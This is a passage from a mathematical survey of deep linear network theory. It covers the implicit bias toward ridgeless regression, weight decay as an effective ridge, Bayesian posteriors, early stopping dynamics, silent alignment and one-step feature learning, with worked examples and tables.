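If the initial weights are tiny, these differences stay close to zero, so all layers have nearly the same nonzero singular values. The last layer is a single row and has only one nonzero singular value, so every layer is close to a rank-one matrix of norm |w|^(1/L). The length of a is then close to |w|^(1−1/L), and the network ends at ŵ, so the ridgeless formula applies without change. When d < n, no direction is perpendicular to all the inputs, and a network that minimises the loss computes ordinary least squares.

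The first layer starts with small random weights in every direction and ends up passing on only the component of x along ŵ. The network therefore learns features, but its test error is the same as that of a model without hidden layers. Depth changes the path and speed of training but not the solution the network reaches.

The argument assumes that the loss reaches zero. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, review results showing that every local minimum of a deep linear network's loss is global, but that the loss also has saddle points. One saddle is where all weights are zero, and gradient flow that starts there never moves. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, prove that the loss reaches zero if each layer starts at least as large as the one after it, in a matrix sense,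 and the last hidden layer starts strictly larger than the output layer. They also prove that, at every depth, the end point tends to ŵ for all initial directions from which the loss reaches zero.

### What moves the end point

**Initial weights of finite size.** Let the entries of W₁(0) be independent Gaussian variables with variance α². The updates of the other layers depend on the first layer only through W₁Xᵀ, so a is independent of W₁(0)B. The second term in w then has mean zero given the rest, and it adds α²|a|²·Tr(ΣB) to the test error. The matrix B is the limit of λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ as λ → 0, and its equivalent is κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, with df₁(κ) = n. Hence

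E ≈ E₀ + α²|a|²·κn,

where E₀ is the ridgeless error. In the example with Σ = I, n = 100, d = 200, |w*| = 1 and σ² = 0.5, κn is 100, E₀ is 1 and |ŵ| is about 1. Initial weights of standard deviation 0.01 then raise the error only to about 1.01. In a very wide network under lazy training, a hardly moves from its initial value, and the network keeps its initial random function in every direction that the data do not cover. If the weights of that function have expected squared length P, the added error is Pκn/d, which is 0.5 in the example at P = 1.

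Chatterji and Long (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, use the same decomposition to bound the error of linear networks of any depth. The part of the error due to label noise is exactly the same as for ŵ, because noise enters only through the part of w in the span of the data. Depth therefore does not affect benign overfitting, and the initial weights can change only the rest of the error. In their simulations with three-layer linear networks and 100 samples, the error rose with the initial scale of either the first or the last layer. In three-layer ReLU networks, it rose with the initial scale of the first layer but not noticeably with that of the last.

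Having several outputs does not by itself break the result, because the rate of change of W₁ is still a combination of training inputs. Chatterji and Long prove their bounds for any number of outputs. The result fails if a hidden layer is too narrow to represent the interpolating matrix, because the loss then cannot reach zero. It also fails when the labels are not outputs at given inputs. In matrix completion, for example, each label is one entry of the matrix W_L…W₁. Yun and colleagues cite results for a related problem, in which small initial weights lead to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). These results require the measurement matrices to commute and the initial layers to be multiples of the identity.

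**Other architectures.** A diagonal network multiplies each coordinate of x by its own chain of weights. With two layers, wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, and gradient flow gives

dwⱼ/dt = (uⱼ² + vⱼ²)·gⱼ,

where g is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to w. The vector g lies in the span of the data, but the factors uⱼ² + vⱼ² differ between coordinates and push w out of that span. Coordinates that are already large also grow faster, which favours sparse solutions. Yun and colleagues prove that a diagonal network minimises a function of w that behaves like a weighted ℓ₁ norm for small initial weights and like a weighted ℓ₂ norm for large ones. They trained three two-layer networks on the single sample x = (1, 2), y = 1. From small initial weights, the fully connected network ended near (0.2, 0.4), which has the smallest ℓ₂ norm. The diagonal network ended near (0, 0.5), which has the smallest ℓ₁ norm,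 and a convolutional network ended near (0.33, 0.33), which is sparse after a Fourier transform. The ridgeless formula applies only to the first of these.

### Weight decay on every layer

Practitioners often add a penalty on all the weights. The objective is then

‖y − Xw‖²/n + λ Σ_ℓ ‖W_ℓ‖², with wᵀ = W_L…W₁,

where ‖W_ℓ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of layer ℓ. Many choices of layers give the same w, and minimising the objective selects the cheapest. The length of a product is at most the product of the norms, so |w| ≤ Π_ℓ ‖W_ℓ‖. The arithmetic mean of the L numbers ‖W_ℓ‖² is at least their geometric mean, so

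Σ_ℓ ‖W_ℓ‖² ≥ L·(Π_ℓ ‖W_ℓ‖²)^(1/L) ≥ L|w|^(2/L).

Rank-one layers of equal norm |w|^(1/L), each aligned with the next, reach this bound. The network therefore minimises

‖y − Xw‖²/n + λL|w|^(2/L).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives, for w ≠ 0,

(Σ̂ + λ_w I)w = Xᵀy/n, with λ_w = λ|w|^(2/L−2).

This is the equation for ridge regression with ridge λ_w. For L = 1, λ_w is λ itself, but for a deeper network λ_w depends on the length of the solution, which in turn depends on λ_w. Solving for λ_w therefore requires a formula for the length of the ridge solution.

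### The length of the ridge solution

Cheng and Montanari's simpler problem, in which we observe each direction separately with Gaussian noise of variance (σ² + E)/n, also gives the length. The ridge estimate in that problem has mean ηₖw*ₖ/(ηₖ + κ) and variance (σ² + E)·ηₖ/(n(ηₖ + κ)²). Summing the mean squares over all directions gives

𝔼|ŵ|² = Σₖ ηₖ²(w*ₖ)²/(ηₖ + κ)² + (σ² + E)·(df₁ − df₂)/(nκ).

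The first term is the squared length of the average weights, and the second is their variance. Wang and colleagues derive an equivalent formula with separate signal and noise parts. For covariances with power-law eigenvalues and inputs whose quadratic forms concentrate, they prove that the formula's relative error is of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. For Σ = I, they find that E = |w*|² − 𝔼|ŵ|² at the best ridge penalty.

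Because |ŵ| hardly varies between large training sets, its formula can replace it in the condition for λ_w. The test error then follows from two coupled equations, one for κ at ridge λ_w and one for λ_w. The simplest way to solve them is to choose λ_w first, compute κ and |ŵ|, and read off the weight decay that produces this ridge:

λ = λ_w·|ŵ|^(2−2/L).

The table does this for Σ = I, q = 2, |w*| = 1 and σ² = 0.5.

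| Ridge λ_w | 𝔼\|ŵ\|² | E | λ for L = 2 | λ for L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.783 | 0.867 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.707 | 0.541 | 0.441 |
| 4 | 0.079 | 0.781 | 1.13 | 0.738 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.857 | 1.47 | 0.801 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.920 | 1.71 | 0.754 |

Every nonzero solution is a ridge solution, so a deep network with well-tuned weight decay cannot have a lower error than well-tuned ridge regression. Depth changes only the ridge λ_w that a given weight decay λ produces. As λ → 0, λ_w also tends to zero, and the solution again tends to ŵ.

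If w* doubles in length while the noise stays the same, the best ridge falls from 1 to 0.25. The best weight decay for a three-layer network falls only from 0.44 to 0.35, because the longer solution lowers λ_w even when λ is fixed.

The other effect is that w = 0 can be a minimum. With two layers, the penalty is 2λ|w|, which is convex, so the objective has a single minimum as a function of w. That minimum is w = 0 when λ is at least |Xᵀy/n|, about 2 in the example, and a ridge solution otherwise. With three or more layers, the penalty is proportional to |w|^(2/L), which rises more steeply near zero than any linear function, so w = 0 is a local minimum for every λ > 0.

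The last column of the table shows that, for L = 3, λ rises to about 0.80 and then falls as the ridge grows. At λ = 0.754 there are two nonzero solutions, with ridges of about 4.5 and 20. The first is a local minimum, and the second is a saddle point between that minimum and w = 0. The solution w = 0 has the lowest objective when λ is above about 0.68, and it is the only solution when λ is above about 0.80. With noisier labels, the solution with the best ridge may not be the global minimum. At σ² = 2 the best ridge is 4, but the three-layer objective is 3.19 at the corresponding solution and 3.00 at w = 0.

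With weight decay, the initial weights have to be large enough, whereas the result without it needed them to be small. For L = 3 and λ = 0.441, aligned layers with norms below about 0.22 shrink to zero, because the penalty gradient is proportional to the norm and the gradient of the fit is proportional to the norm squared.

With several outputs, weight decay is no longer equivalent to ridge regression. The smallest penalty among all factorisations W = W_L…W₁ of a matrix W is λL·Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/L), where the sᵢ are the singular values of W. For L = 2 this is proportional to the nuclear norm, which favours matrices of low rank.

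### Bayesian networks

Bayesian inference can also train every layer. It starts with independent Gaussian priors on the weights and conditions on the training data to get a posterior distribution over networks. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lecture notes* that gradient descent with added random noise will sample from this posterior if it runs long enough. The simplest case has d > n and conditions on fitting the labels exactly.

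*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) shows that the posterior mean is ŵ for every training set, depth and choice of widths. The data fix the part of w in the span of the inputs. The prior is the same in all directions, so the part of w perpendicular to that span is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, and it averages to zero. The average prediction therefore has the ridgeless error E₀.

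Depth affects only the length of the perpendicular part. For fixed upper layers, the Gaussian first layer makes the coordinates of w independent Gaussians with common variance S/d, so S is the expected squared length of w. With a single layer, S equals its prior value P whatever the data. In a deeper network, S depends on the upper layers, and the part of w that the data determine contains information about S.

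The value of S after training follows from a short calculation. Hidden layer ℓ, of width N_ℓ, multiplies S by a random factor t_ℓ, so S = P·Π_ℓ t_ℓ. For wide layers, the logarithm of the prior density of t_ℓ is (N_ℓ/2)(ln t_ℓ − t_ℓ), up to constants. The logarithm of the probability density of the labels is −(n/2)(ln S + ν/S), up to constants, where

ν = |ŵ|²·d/n

is the squared length that w would have if its perpendicular coordinates were as large as the others. Maximising the sum over all t_ℓ gives

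N_ℓ(t_ℓ − 1) = n(ν/S − 1) for every hidden layer ℓ.

If the layers are much wider than n, each t_ℓ is 1 and S stays at P. Narrower layers move S towards ν. A random draw from the posterior has the test error

E = E₀ + S·κn/d,

which is E₀ + S(1 − n/d) for Σ = I.

Li and Sompolinsky (2021) derived the scalar S in the limit where n and the widths grow in proportion at fixed depth. They worked with the kernel, the matrix of covariances between the network's outputs on different inputs. Before training, the kernel is proportional to XXᵀ/d, and according to Helias and colleagues' summary, training changes only its overall scale. When the fit is exact, rescaling the kernel doesn't change the average prediction, which agrees with the symmetry argument.

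Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also took d to infinity, assumed Σ = I, averaged over the data, and compared these networks with frozen networks. The table makes this comparison for one hidden layer, with n = 100, d = 200, |w*| = 1, σ² = 0.5 and P = 4, using the error of a single draw from the posterior.

| Hidden width N | Frozen hidden layer | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
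| 110 | 11.2 | 2.44 |
| 340 | 2.83 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.91 | 2.90 |
| Infinite | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Training the hidden layer removes the peak in error at N = n, because a network with one output can represent any linear function with a single hidden unit if that unit's input weights are trained. The trained network's error changes monotonically with N, from a value set by S = ν for narrow layers to one set by S = P for wide layers, so the best width is always at one of these extremes.

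In wide networks the two errors are almost equal. Expanding both formulas to first order in n/N, for noise-free labels and L − 1 hidden layers of width N, gives the same expression:

E ≈ (1 − n/d)·[|w*|² + P + (L − 1)(n/N)(|w*|² − P)].

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues concluded that the leading correction to the infinite-width error is not enough to tell whether the hidden layers learned anything. The error formulas for trained hidden layers and for fixed random ones first differ at second order.

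Hanin and Zlokapa allow the depth to grow too. Their exact formulas hold for any finite n, d, depth and widths, and use a family of special functions called Meijer G-functions. With the prior variances scaled so that P = 1 at every depth, and with n and L much smaller than N, the equation for S becomes

ln S = D·(ν/S − 1), where D = (L − 1)·n/N.

Depth, sample size and width therefore enter only through the combination D, the effective depth of the posterior. Doubling the number of hidden layers has the same effect on S as doubling the number of samples at fixed ν. As D grows, S tends to ν, the value that maximises the evidence, which is the probability density of the training labels under the model. A shallow network reaches this value only if we tune the prior variance to the data.

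Hanin and Zlokapa call this limit optimal extrapolation, but it does not minimise the test error. Take Σ = I, q = 2, noise-free labels and |w*| = 2, so ν = 4. The average prediction has an error of 2.0 at every depth. The error of a single draw is 2.5 at D = 0 (S = 1), 3.1 at D = 1 (S = 2.2) and 3.8 at D = 10 (S = 3.6). The deeper network makes larger errors because its random part is larger. However, its estimate of uncertainty is better, because as S approaches 4, the variance of the predictions approaches 2.0, the squared error of the average prediction.

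Depth affects the average prediction if the Bayesian model allows for label noise instead of requiring an exact fit. For a given S and noise variance σ², the posterior average is the ridge solution with ridge σ²q/S. Hanin and Zlokapa do not treat this case, but the calculation with S extends to it. For Σ = I, the best ridge is σ²q/|w*|², and the value of S that maximises the evidence estimates |w*|². A network with a large effective depth should therefore come close to the best ridge without tuning its prior variance, though its predictions would still belong to the family that ridge regression produces.

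## How does the test error change during training?

A linear network with a single output, trained from small initial weights, ends at the ridgeless solution whatever its depth, but its test error is often lowest well before the end. For one trained layer, a deterministic equivalent gives the test error throughout training. In deeper networks, the layers' weight matrices are multiplied together, which makes the training equations nonlinear, and the known results cover only special cases.

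### One trained layer

Gradient flow on ‖y − Xw‖²/n follows dw/dt = Xᵀy/n − Σ̂w, if we measure time in units that absorb a factor of 2. Starting from w = 0, it gives

w* − w(t) = e^(−tΣ̂)w* − Σ̂⁻¹(I − e^(−tΣ̂))Xᵀε/n.

Along an eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue μ, the unlearned part of the target shrinks as e^(−tμ). Squaring and averaging over the label noise gives the test error at time t:

E(t) = 𝔼[w*ᵀe^(−tΣ̂)Σe^(−tΣ̂)w*] + (σ²/n)·𝔼 Tr[ΣΣ̂⁻¹(I − e^(−tΣ̂))²].

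The exponential is an integral over resolvents with imaginary ridges:

e^(−tΣ̂) = (1/2π) ∫ e^(iωt)(Σ̂ + iωI)⁻¹ dω.

The noise term contains a single function of Σ̂, so it requires the deterministic equivalent of only one resolvent. The signal term has an exponential of Σ̂ on each side of Σ. Since Σ and Σ̂ do not commute, the two exponentials cannot be combined, and the term contains a product of two resolvents whose ridges, iω and iω′, generally differ.

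### The equivalent for two ridges

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, derive the equivalent of such a product. With κ and κ′ for the effective ridges that belong to λ and λ′, it is

λλ′(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ̂ + λ′I)⁻¹ ≃ κκ′·Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹(Σ + κ′I)⁻¹/(1 − γ(κ, κ′)),

γ(κ, κ′) = Tr[Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻¹(Σ + κ′I)⁻¹]/n.

They obtain it with the same kind of series expansion as for a single resolvent. A shorter route uses only results from earlier sections. Write G and G′ for the two resolvents. Because G − G′ = (λ′ − λ)GG′,

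GΣ̂G′ = (Σ̂G − Σ̂G′)/(λ′ − λ).

The right-hand side contains only single resolvents. Its equivalent is Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹(Σ + κ′I)⁻¹ times (κ′ − κ)/(λ′ − λ), and subtracting the equations for κ and κ′ shows that this ratio equals 1/(1 − γ(κ, κ′)). The second step is to replace the Σ̂ in the middle by Σ. Leaving out sample i gives Gxᵢ = (λ/κ)G₋ᵢxᵢ up to small errors, and the same holds for G′, so GΣ̂G′ ≃ (λλ′/κκ′)·GΣG′. Combining the two steps gives the formula.

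As λ′ approaches λ, γ(κ, κ′) becomes the variance factor γ, the ratio (κ′ − κ)/(λ′ − λ) becomes the derivative dκ/dλ = 1/(1 − γ), and the formula reduces to the one used for the test error of ridge regression. For example, if Σ = I, q = 2, λ = 1 and λ′ = 4, the effective ridges are κ = 2.414 and κ′ = 5.702. Then γ(κ, κ′) is 0.087, and both the ratio and 1/(1 − γ(κ, κ′)) equal 1.096.

Atanasov and colleagues also allow any fixed matrix in the place of Σ. This gives the ridge error when the test inputs have a different covariance Σ′:

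κ²·w*ᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹Σ′(Σ + κI)⁻¹w* + (bias² + σ²)·γ′/(1 − γ), with γ′ = Tr[ΣΣ′(Σ + κI)⁻²]/n.

Here bias² is the squared bias on the training distribution.

### Early stopping

For Σ = I, we can compute the error curve from the Marchenko–Pastur law alone, because the signal term is |w*|² times the average of e^(−2tμ) under that law. The table shows the curve for the earlier example with q = 2, |w*| = 1 and σ² = 0.5.

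| Time t | Signal term | Noise term | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.63 | 0.608 | 0.104 | 0.712 |
| 1 | 0.565 | 0.161 | 0.726 |
| 3 | 0.511 | 0.333 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.976 |
| ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Stopping at t = 0.63 gives almost the same error as the best ridge, whose error is 0.707. Along each eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue μ, early stopping recovers a fraction 1 − e^(−tμ) of the signal and ridge regression recovers μ/(μ + λ). If t = 1/λ, the two fractions never differ by more than 0.20. Each eigenvalue, however small, contributes at most 0.41σ²t/n to the noise term under early stopping and at most σ²/(4nλ) under ridge regression, so stopping early removes the peak at d = n.

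The best ridge penalty still gives a slightly lower test error than early stopping in this example, because λ = σ²q/|w*|² is optimal for every eigenvalue. With the same λ, the best stopping time for an eigenvalue μ is ln(1 + μ/λ)/μ. This time depends on μ, so no single stopping time is optimal for all eigenvalues. Early stopping has an advantage when the target is very smooth and data are plentiful, because ridge regression shrinks the strongest direction by a relative amount of order λ, while gradient flow learns that direction exponentially fast.

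Practitioners train on random batches instead of the full data set. The noise from the batches adds the following term to the test error, where χ is the step size divided by the batch size and E_train(u) is the training loss at time u:

χ ∫₀ᵗ Tr[ΣΣ̂e^(−2(t−u)Σ̂)]·E_train(u) du.

Atanasov and colleagues take this equation from earlier work and evaluate it with deterministic equivalents. When d > n and the step size is small enough for stable training, the training loss and the batch noise both go to zero, and the fit still ends at the minimum-norm solution. When d < n, the training loss levels off above zero and the batch noise persists. With n = 200, d = 100, σ² = 0.5, a step size of 0.1 and batches of 50, the batch noise raises the final error from 0.50 to about 0.53.

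If the input directions have very different variances, a signal can also appear in the spectrum of the weights during training and later disappear. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, train a linear map with as many outputs as inputs on noisy labels from a rank-one target. In their main example, half of the input directions have 100 times the variance of the other half. The weights along the high-variance directions fit the target first, and an eigenvalue separates from the bulk of the spectrum of the symmetrised weights. Later the weights along the low-variance directions fit the noise, and for intermediate signal strengths the eigenvalue rejoins the bulk. When all directions have equal variance, an eigenvalue that has separated stays separate.

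This result is about the weights, and the test error is less sensitive to the same noise. The noise variance is 100 times larger in a slow direction's weights than in a fast direction's, but the test error multiplies it by an input variance that is 100 times smaller.

### Why depth makes learning sequential

With several layers, the gradient of each layer contains the product of all the others. The simplest case has whitened inputs, which means Σ̂ = I, and layers whose singular vectors already line up with each other and with those of the correlation matrix between outputs and inputs. Each singular value c of that matrix then has its own equation. If all L layers contribute equally, the strength z of the corresponding mode in the network obeys

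dz/dt = L·z^(2 − 2/L)·(c − z).

For L = 1, every mode reaches half its final strength at t = 0.69, however strong it is. For L = 2, the growth rate is proportional to z, so a mode that starts small stays small for a long time and then rises quickly. Modes with c = 3, 1 and 0.3 that start at z = 10⁻⁶ reach half their final strength at t = 2.5, 6.9 and 21, respectively.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations for deep linear networks in this setting in 2013. Wendin and Altafini describe the resulting loss curve as long, nearly flat stretches with a sharp drop each time the network learns another singular value, from the largest to the smallest. If the initial weights are far from zero, the network learns all the singular values at the same time and converges faster.

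For a single output and inputs that are not whitened, small initial weights still simplify the problem, because every layer stays close to rank one. Let w be the weights of the whole network, û = w/|w| their direction, and g = Xᵀ(y − Xw)/n. Then

dw/dt = |w|^(2 − 2/L)·[g + (L − 1)(ûᵀg)û].

Watanabe and colleagues credit the reduced equations for this rank-one regime to *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2017). Depth speeds up growth along the current direction by a factor of L relative to turning towards a new one. The equation holds for any training set, but it is nonlinear in w. Its solution is therefore no longer a function of Σ̂ applied to a fixed vector, and the equivalents for resolvents do not give its average.

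At the start of training, w is tiny and g is Xᵀy/n, so a two-layer network first aligns with that vector. In the example with Σ = I, q = 2 and σ² = 0.5, this vector has squared length 4 and inner product 1 with w*. Its best multiple has a test error of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, which is lower than the error of 1.0 at the end of training.

### Two phases on spiked data

Watanabe and colleagues solve the two-layer case for the spiked covariance Σ = I + s·vvᵀ, a unit-length target whose cosine with v is A, and noiseless labels. They let n go to infinity with d fixed, so Σ̂ = Σ and the training and test errors follow the same curve.

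Let e₁ be the direction of Σw*, and let e₂ be the direction perpendicular to it in the plane of Σw* and w*. The initial gradient points along e₁. No gradient drives the weights in the other d − 2 directions, which can only shrink. The hidden units also all follow a single pattern, so two numbers u₁ and u₂, the first layer's weights along e₁ and e₂, describe the network. The conservation law from the last section fixes the size of the second layer, a = √(u₁² + u₂²). The equations are

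du₁/dt = a·b − a²(h₁u₁ − νu₂),

du₂/dt = a²(νu₁ − h₂u₂),

where b = |Σw*|, h₁ and h₂ are the variances of the inputs along e₁ and e₂, and ν is minus their covariance. The sign of e₂ is chosen so that ν is not negative. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the full network stays within a constant multiple of the initial scale of this solution at all times.

While the weights are small, only the term a·b matters, and u₁ grows exponentially at rate b. In this phase, u₂ is provably at most of order u₁³. The growth of u₁ ends near u₁² = b/h₁, and then the coupling ν makes u₂ grow while u₁ adjusts.

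One of their simulations uses s = 20, A = 0.3, d = 30, a width of 50, 10,000 samples and an initial scale of 10⁻⁵. For these values b is 6.4, h₁ is 20.6, h₂ is 1.45 and ν is 2.96. Their formula for the length of the early phase,

ln(b/(h₁·scale²))/(2b),

gives 1.7, compared with 11.5 without a spike. By then the network has learned almost only the spike direction, and the error has dropped from 2.80 to about 0.82. The remaining error comes from the part of w* perpendicular to v. They bound the duration of the later phase by an expression that scales as 1/h₂. In this example u₂ reaches 95% of its final value after at most another 4.2 units of time. The simulated weights follow the reduced equations closely, and the loss shows a plateau, a sharp drop and a slow decline.

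The later phase disappears when ν = 0, which happens when there is no spike or when the target is parallel or perpendicular to it. A stronger spike, or one better aligned with the target, speeds up the early phase and increases the share of the loss removed in that phase.

The analysis of the end of training instead uses the proportional limit with d > n, where the ridgeless error formula for a spiked covariance applies. At q = 3, with s = 20 and A = 0.3, the formula predicts an error of 0.63, or 22% of the target's variance, compared with 67% without a spike. In experiments on two-layer networks with d = 3,000 and a width of 3,000, for several values of s and A and a range of q, the average errors over ten trials were close to the predictions.

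The two halves of the analysis use different limits, so they do not give a test error curve for a network with limited data. The path also depends on the initial weights being small and the network having only two layers.

### Silent alignment

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) tracks all the directions that a network with many outputs can learn at once. The input, hidden and output dimensions grow in proportion, with fewer hidden units than inputs. The output layer starts at zero and the input layer at a random matrix with orthogonal columns, scaled so that the network's squared weights are of order ρ. The paper assumes whitened inputs, Σ̂ = I, which requires n ≥ d. The training equations then depend on the data only through the correlation matrix C between outputs and inputs, and they have a closed-form solution.

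For small ρ, training has two timescales:

- At times of order one, the singular vectors of the network's weight matrix turn towards those of C. The singular values are still of order ρ, so the loss stays at its initial value.
- At times t = τ·ln(1/ρ), the network has learned every singular value of C above 1/(2τ) and none below it, up to the limit that its width sets on the rank. The loss falls only in this phase.

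This happens because training amplifies a direction with singular value x by e^(2xt) while the weights are small. The ratio of two such factors changes at times of order one, which is enough to rotate the singular vectors, but a single factor needs a time of order ln(1/ρ) to offset the small initial weights. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named the early phase silent alignment in 2022.

If the hidden layer has more units than the rank of C, the distance between the learned and final input directions shrinks exponentially. If it has fewer, the network must separate neighbouring singular values at the cutoff, and the squared distance shrinks only as 1/t. Simulations with d = 500 agree with both predictions. In small networks the loss falls in steps, one for each singular value, and as d grows the steps merge into a smooth curve.

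Martin and colleagues do not compute test error. They study how the network fits C, which contains label noise as well as signal, and point out that learning the largest singular values first helps only if those values reflect signal. As a rough example, with 100 inputs, 100 outputs, 10,000 samples and unit noise variance, the noise alone gives C singular values up to about 0.2. For ρ = 10⁻⁸, the network has learned modes above 1 by t = 9 but starts to learn modes of size 0.2 only at t = 46. Stopping between these times would keep the strong modes and leave out the noise. Early stopping cannot separate them this way when a single layer is trained on whitened inputs, because that layer learns every mode at the same rate.

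Whitening removes the spread in the eigenvalues of Σ̂, which caused most of the difficulties in earlier sections. Martin and colleagues expect the early alignment to survive without whitening, because Σ̂ enters the equations only at higher order while the weights are small. The later phase is less certain, because the order of learning may then depend on the path. For L > 2 layers that start aligned, with weights of scale √ρ, the waiting time is of order ρ^(−(L−2)/2), much longer than the ln(1/ρ) for two layers.

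### Random initial weights and limited data

*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) predicts the test error over time for any depth. The analysis lets the number of samples, the width N and the input dimension grow together while the number of training steps stays fixed. The initial weights are random and need not be small. The inputs have covariance I, and the target is linear with optional label noise.

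Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, comes from the physics of disordered materials. Because the network is linear, the errors on all the samples can be combined before passing through the layers, so each layer needs only one forward and one backward signal per training step. In the limit, the units of a layer behave like independent draws from a single random process. This process is described by correlation functions, which give the covariance between the signals at two times, and response functions, which measure how much a small push at one time changes the signal later. These functions define the process and are also averages over it, so they solve a closed set of self-consistent equations, much as κ does for ridge regression. For one trained layer, Atanasov and colleagues identify the response function for limited data with λ/κ at an imaginary ridge, and the correlation function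 with the two-ridge equivalent.

The predicted excess error has three parts:

- a bias, the error of the average network over many training sets and initialisations
- a variance due to limited width, with a prefactor proportional to d/N
- a variance due to limited data, with a prefactor proportional to q.

Limited data also affect the test error through a memory term. When training reuses the same samples at every step, earlier updates influence the current training errors, and a gap between training and test error slowly builds up. In the simulations, networks with four hidden layers fit small training sets faster, and after long training the test error could rise with the sample size before falling, as in double descent. With a fresh batch at every step, the error fell steadily as width and batch size increased. Small batches slowed training but did not leave a permanent error as long as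 training was stable.

The effect of width depends on how the weights are scaled. If the scaling lets the hidden layers change by an amount that does not shrink with width, wider networks train faster and the best learning rate stays about the same. Under the scaling that leads to lazy training, the best learning rate increases with width.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also apply an approximate version of the theory to power-law covariances. When the width is very large and training uses fresh samples, the error of a linear model falls with training time t as t^(−2r), where r is the source exponent. Networks that learn features match this rate for r ≥ 1/2, but for r < 1/2, where w* has infinite length, their error falls as t^(−4r/(1 + 2r)). At r = 0.25, the decay exponent rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The improvement is the same at every depth they consider.

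Solving the equations requires storing functions of every pair of training steps. The memory and computation needed grow quickly with training time, so the theory is most useful for short training runs. It does not cover the long delays in learning that follow a very small initialisation, because the number of steps stays fixed as the network grows.

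## When does one step of feature learning lower the test error?

Computing the test error of a deep linear network over a whole training run requires solving equations numerically, but for a single gradient step the test error has a closed formula at any depth. Shaunak Bhandarkar and Boris Hanin derive this formula in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* and use it to ask when learned features predict better than the raw inputs.

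Bhandarkar and Hanin study a network with hidden layers of width N and one output. All weights start as independent Gaussians, scaled so that the initial output is close to zero and the hidden layers change by an amount that does not shrink as N grows. They train the network for one gradient step of size η on the squared loss. In this section, η is the step size, not an eigenvalue of Σ. They then discard the output layer and fit ridge regression on the activations of hidden layer ℓ, using the same training set. Before the gradient step, this procedure is equivalent to ridge regression on x, which is therefore the baseline.

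### How the hidden layers change

Ridge regression on the activations requires only their kernel, which here includes a factor of 1/N. Let N go to infinity with the data fixed. Before the step, the kernel matrix of the training inputs is K = XXᵀ/d in every layer, because a wide random linear layer preserves inner products. After the step it is

K + (η²c_ℓ/n²)·K y yᵀ K, with c_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6.

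For any two inputs x and x′, this is the same as the kernel

xᵀ(I + ζ·bbᵀ)x′/d, with b = Xᵀy/n and ζ = η²c_ℓ/d.

The vector b appears because the network's initial output is zero. The error on each sample is then its label, and the gradient of every layer depends on the samples only through the sum of yᵢxᵢ. The average of b is Σw*, so b points towards the target, with more weight on directions of high input variance. But b is a noisy estimate, and in the earlier example with Σ = I, q = 2 and σ² = 0.5, the squared cosine between b and w* is only 1/4.

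The coefficient c_ℓ is the sum 1 + 4 + 9 + … + ℓ². Let g_ℓ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activations of layer ℓ. Updating the weights just below layer ℓ moves its activations by one unit along g_ℓ. Changes from lower layers also reach layer ℓ through the initial weights. The transpose of these weights maps g_ℓ to g_{ℓ−1}, so a component of ℓ − 1 units along g_{ℓ−1} becomes ℓ − 1 units along g_ℓ, for a total of ℓ. The initial weights also scatter the change from below into random directions perpendicular to g_ℓ, with squared length c_{ℓ−1}. Adding the two squared lengths gives c_ℓ = ℓ² + c_{ℓ−1}.

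Bhandarkar and Hanin checked this in networks with ten hidden layers and widths of up to 5,000. At large widths, the measured coefficients matched the formula, whose value rises from 1 in the first layer to 385 in the tenth.

The number ζ measures how strongly the step changes the features. With d = 5,000, reaching ζ = 10 takes a step size of about 224 in the first layer, 11 in the tenth and 1 in the fiftieth. If the step size and the layer stay fixed while d grows, ζ tends to zero and the step has no effect on the predictions.

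### Why the new predictor is a multiple of the old one

Ridge regression with the new kernel minimises

‖y − Xw‖²/n + λ·wᵀ(I + ζ·bbᵀ)⁻¹w,

which penalises weights along b less than before. By the Sherman–Morrison identity, the inverse is I − ζ·bbᵀ/(1 + ζ|b|²). Setting the gradient to zero then gives

(Σ̂ + λI)w = b + [λζ(bᵀw)/(1 + ζ|b|²)]·b.

The right-hand side is a multiple of b, and the plain ridge solution is ŵ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹b. The new solution is therefore w = mŵ. Solving for the factor m gives

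m = 1 + λζ·bᵀŵ/(1 + ζ·bᵀΣ̂ŵ).

Both bᵀŵ and bᵀΣ̂ŵ are at least zero, so m is at least 1. Bhandarkar and Hanin call this effect inflation. Without a ridge, m equals 1 and the step changes nothing.

In the earlier example with structured frozen weights, strengthening one direction of the first layer reduced the error far more, because that direction was the target. Here the network estimates the direction from the training labels, and ridge regression already uses that estimate, so only the overall scale of the predictor can change.

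For large n and d, the deterministic equivalents give m without simulation. Let V = w*ᵀΣw* + σ² be the variance of the labels and let t = κ·w*ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻¹w*, as for frozen layers. For inputs with variance 1 in all but a few directions,

|b|² ≈ w*ᵀΣ²w* + qV, bᵀŵ ≈ V − (λ/κ)(t + σ²),

and bᵀΣ̂ŵ equals |b|² − λ·bᵀŵ.

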